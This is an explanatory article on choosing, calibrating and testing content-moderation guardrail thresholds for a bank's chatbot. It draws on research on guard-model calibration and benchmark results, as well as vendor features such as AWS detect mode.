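If a miss is nine times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking is a 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, probability of harm. The bank should then block a message that is 85% likely to be harmless, because its 15% chance of being harmful is above the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

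If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1/6. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine learning library scikit-learn, gives 1/5. That is the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss, which is easy to confuse with the threshold.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often messages are sensitive, so that about 10% of the messages it scores at 0.1 are sensitive. If only 2% are, blocking at that score would stop 49 harmless messages for each sensitive one, which is far too many when a miss is nine times as bad as a false block.

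*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. The researchers grouped each model's verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0%. The best averages were 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for assistants' answers, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

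A guard model can classify content well and still have misleading confidence scores. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

An operator can often correct the scores without retraining the model. One method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before the software converts them into a probability. With Shieldstral's formula, raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give 0.88, but dividing both by 2 first gives 0.73. The operator chooses the constant that best fits a set of labelled messages. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better for answers. For prompts, they had more success with contextual calibration, which corrects for a model's general tendency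 to favour one verdict and doesn't need labelled messages.

Scores also need adjusting if sensitive messages are rarer in live use than in the data used for calibration. Elkan derives the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

live odds for a message = odds from its score × (overall odds in live use / overall odds in the calibration data)

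Suppose half of the calibration messages asked for advice, but only 1% of live messages do. The overall odds of a request have then fallen from 1 to 1/99. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, which the correction reduces to 9/99, a probability of about 0.08. The bank's threshold is 0.1, so it should let this message through and block only messages that score above about 0.92. The correction assumes that the proportion of requests has changed, but that the requests and the harmless messages are otherwise similar to those in the calibration set.

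The bank can avoid much of this by trying several thresholds on labelled messages and calculating the total penalty for each. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, recommends this because the theoretical threshold isn't always best in practice. Here are invented results for 10,000 messages in the live mix, with a penalty of 1 for each false block and 9 for each miss.

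| Score needed for a block | Requests missed | Harmless messages blocked | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No guardrail | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 60 | 330 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 198 | 288 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 600 | 636 |

A threshold of 0.8 costs the least here, and 0.5 costs more than twice as much even though it catches more requests. The bank should test the chosen threshold on messages it didn't use to choose it. Rahbar and colleagues did this for their embedding models by choosing a threshold on four-fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set.

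### How many test messages are enough

A guardrail that catches every sensitive message in a test may still miss many in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability that it catches all of *n* sensitive test messages is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 messages, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a perfect result on 300 messages is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

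In general, if there are no misses in *n* messages, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 sensitive messages without a miss. If 1% of its traffic is sensitive, it would have to sample about 300,000 messages at random to get that many.

Adding paraphrases doesn't solve this problem. If the 300 messages are ten versions each of 30 requests, the guardrail will tend to give the same result on every version of a request. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as a test of 30 messages, and the miss rate could be as high as 10%.

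### Why benchmark rankings don't transfer

ShieldGemma's F1 was only 17.3% on Choi and colleagues' benchmark of financial, medical and legal prompts, mostly because of its threshold. The table gives averages for the three fields, and the last column shows how many harmful prompts each model would catch if its threshold were set to block 5% of the harmless ones.

| Guard model | F1 | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts caught at 5% blocked |
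|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 17.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 58.2% | 9.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5% | 73.1% | 25.2% | 35.3% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 75.3% | 3.2% | 78.2% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 89.5% | 2.4% | 91.3% |

When all three block the same share of harmless prompts, ShieldGemma catches more harmful prompts than either version of Llama Guard, and the newer Llama Guard catches more than the older one. Comparing guardrails at an equal block rate also changes the top of the ranking for assistants' answers. ExpGuard's F1 is 15 points higher than WildGuard's, but both catch 64.2% of harmful answers when each blocks 1% of harmless ones.

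ShieldGemma blocked 95% of the dangerous medical questions in Li and colleagues' test (1,044 of 1,100), but only 24% of the harmful prompts in the medical part of Choi and colleagues' test. The threshold probably explains some of this gap, because ShieldGemma also blocked only 0.3% of Choi and colleagues' harmless medical prompts, compared with 5.3% of the harmless exam questions in Li and colleagues' main results. At a threshold that blocks 5% of Choi and colleagues' harmless medical prompts, it would catch 55% of the harmful ones. That closes a little under half of the gap, although the two sets of harmless questions may not be equally difficult.

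The harmful prompts differ too. Li and colleagues ask about poisoning, overdoses, chemical weapons and similar dangers, and they rate 82% of their questions as high or critical risk. Choi and colleagues' medical prompts include many requests for unqualified professional advice, like the one about Durkan's test. A model trained to detect danger could easily catch a question about poisoning someone but let through one about pressing on a nerve.

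Policy wording may also matter, because ShieldGemma judges text against a policy in its prompt. A policy against dangerous content fits a question about covert poisoning much better than one about hiding losses in a company's accounts. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since Li and colleagues used a version with 2 billion parameters and Choi and colleagues used one with 9 billion. Separating these causes would require running the same version on both benchmarks with the same policy and threshold.

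Calibration doesn't transfer between datasets either. ShieldGemma's calibration error was 2.7% on ToxicChat, a set of messages that people sent to a chatbot, but 43.3% on Choi and colleagues' prompts. A bank that checked the scores only on ToxicChat would have missed the larger error.

### Running a rule without blocking

Before a rule starts blocking customers, the bank can run it on live messages and only record what it detects. AWS introduced this option, called detect mode, in April 2025. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes it as a preview of the expected results.

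AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses a violence filter as an example. At the "high" setting, the filter blocks a message even if the classifier has low confidence that it is violent. In detect mode, the record shows the match, the confidence level and that the filter took no action. If many low-confidence matches are harmless, the operator can choose a weaker setting before turning on blocking.

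The bank can also use these records to apply the cost rule when a product reports only confidence levels. With a threshold of 0.1, it should block low-confidence matches if more than 10% of them are sensitive. It can estimate that share by reading a few hundred of them.

A rule in detect mode doesn't protect anyone. A two-week trial is probably acceptable for investment advice, but for self-harm, the bank should keep its existing safeguards on and run only the new rule in detect mode.

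### Reading messages that the guardrail passed

AWS suggests using detect mode to analyse both false positives and false negatives. The list of matches helps only with false positives, because a missed request doesn't appear on it. To find false negatives, someone has to read messages that the rule didn't flag.

A simple random sample is inefficient. The bank's guardrail in the first example let 9,712 messages through, ten of which asked for investment advice. A random sample of 300 of those messages would have a 73% chance of containing none of the ten.

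The bank will usually find more misses by concentrating on messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there are 500 of these, including eight of the ten misses. If staff read half of them, they should find about four misses and count each one twice in the estimate. They should also read a smaller random sample of the low-scoring messages, because the classifier may have given a very low score to a request like the savings question. A word list gives no scores, so the bank could instead give a language model a written policy and have it pick out suspicious messages for staff to read.

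### Testing again after a change

The bank should repeat its tests whenever it changes the word list, the policy, the guard model or the main model. Changing the main model changes the text that a check on answers has to judge. When Liu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on answers from ten language models, its F1 ranged from 60.0% to 91.2%. Some of that variation may come from how many harmful answers each model gave, since precision falls when harmful answers are rare.

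Comparing two versions on the same messages is more informative than comparing their overall scores. Suppose an old and a new version give different verdicts on 15 messages, and the new one is right on 12 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time. Rahbar and colleagues used this method, McNemar's test, to compare language models with keyword patterns. Staff should also read the three messages that the new version got wrong, because one of them might be about fraud.

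Vendors can change a guardrail without the customer doing anything, as AWS does when it updates its models. The bank could run a fixed set of a few hundred messages every night and alert staff if more verdicts change than usual. It should add newly discovered misses to a separate set and keep the fixed set unchanged, so that it can compare results over time.

### Complaints and abandoned chats

After launch, customers' behaviour gives some evidence of false blocks. Complaints are the clearest sign, but most people don't complain, so ten complaints could mean ten false blocks or several hundred. The bank could add a button labelled "This isn't what I asked" under its fixed message. It could also count the customers who immediately reword a blocked question, although some of them will be trying to get around the rule.

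Customers abandon chats for many reasons, so the bank needs a comparison group. It could log a random 5% of the messages that match its investment rule without blocking them, and block the rest. If 40% of customers leave after a block and 25% leave when the rule only logs the match, blocking drives away about 15 in every 100. Some of those customers did ask for investment advice, so staff still need to read a sample of the blocked messages. The bank shouldn't run this experiment on fraud or self-harm, where withholding the guardrail's response could hurt someone.

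Reviewers need the original text to decide whether a block was right. According to AWS, blocked content appears as plain text in its logs if the customer has turned on logging. The bank should limit how long it keeps these logs.

### What vendors disclose

Vendors usually describe their settings in more detail than their accuracy. AWS's guide to creating a guardrail lists each type of filter, and its guide to detect mode explains how customers can evaluate them, but neither gives an error rate. Other companies publish improvements without the figures needed to interpret them. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks but did not report a miss rate. OpenAI reported a 65% fall in inadequate responses about self-harm but did not give the starting rate.

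Researchers tend to disclose more. Choi and colleagues published their code, data and model, so anyone can repeat their test or choose another threshold. Rahbar and colleagues couldn't release customers' calls, but they published their prompts, their instructions to labellers and the results for each method.

Each customer writes its own definition of a denied topic, so vendors can't reasonably be expected to publish one accuracy figure for it. They could still publish results for a few standard definitions, such as investment advice at a retail bank. A useful report would include recall and the false positive rate at a stated threshold, the source of the test messages, who labelled them, and the version tested. Before buying, the bank can ask for this report and for advance notice of any change to the model.
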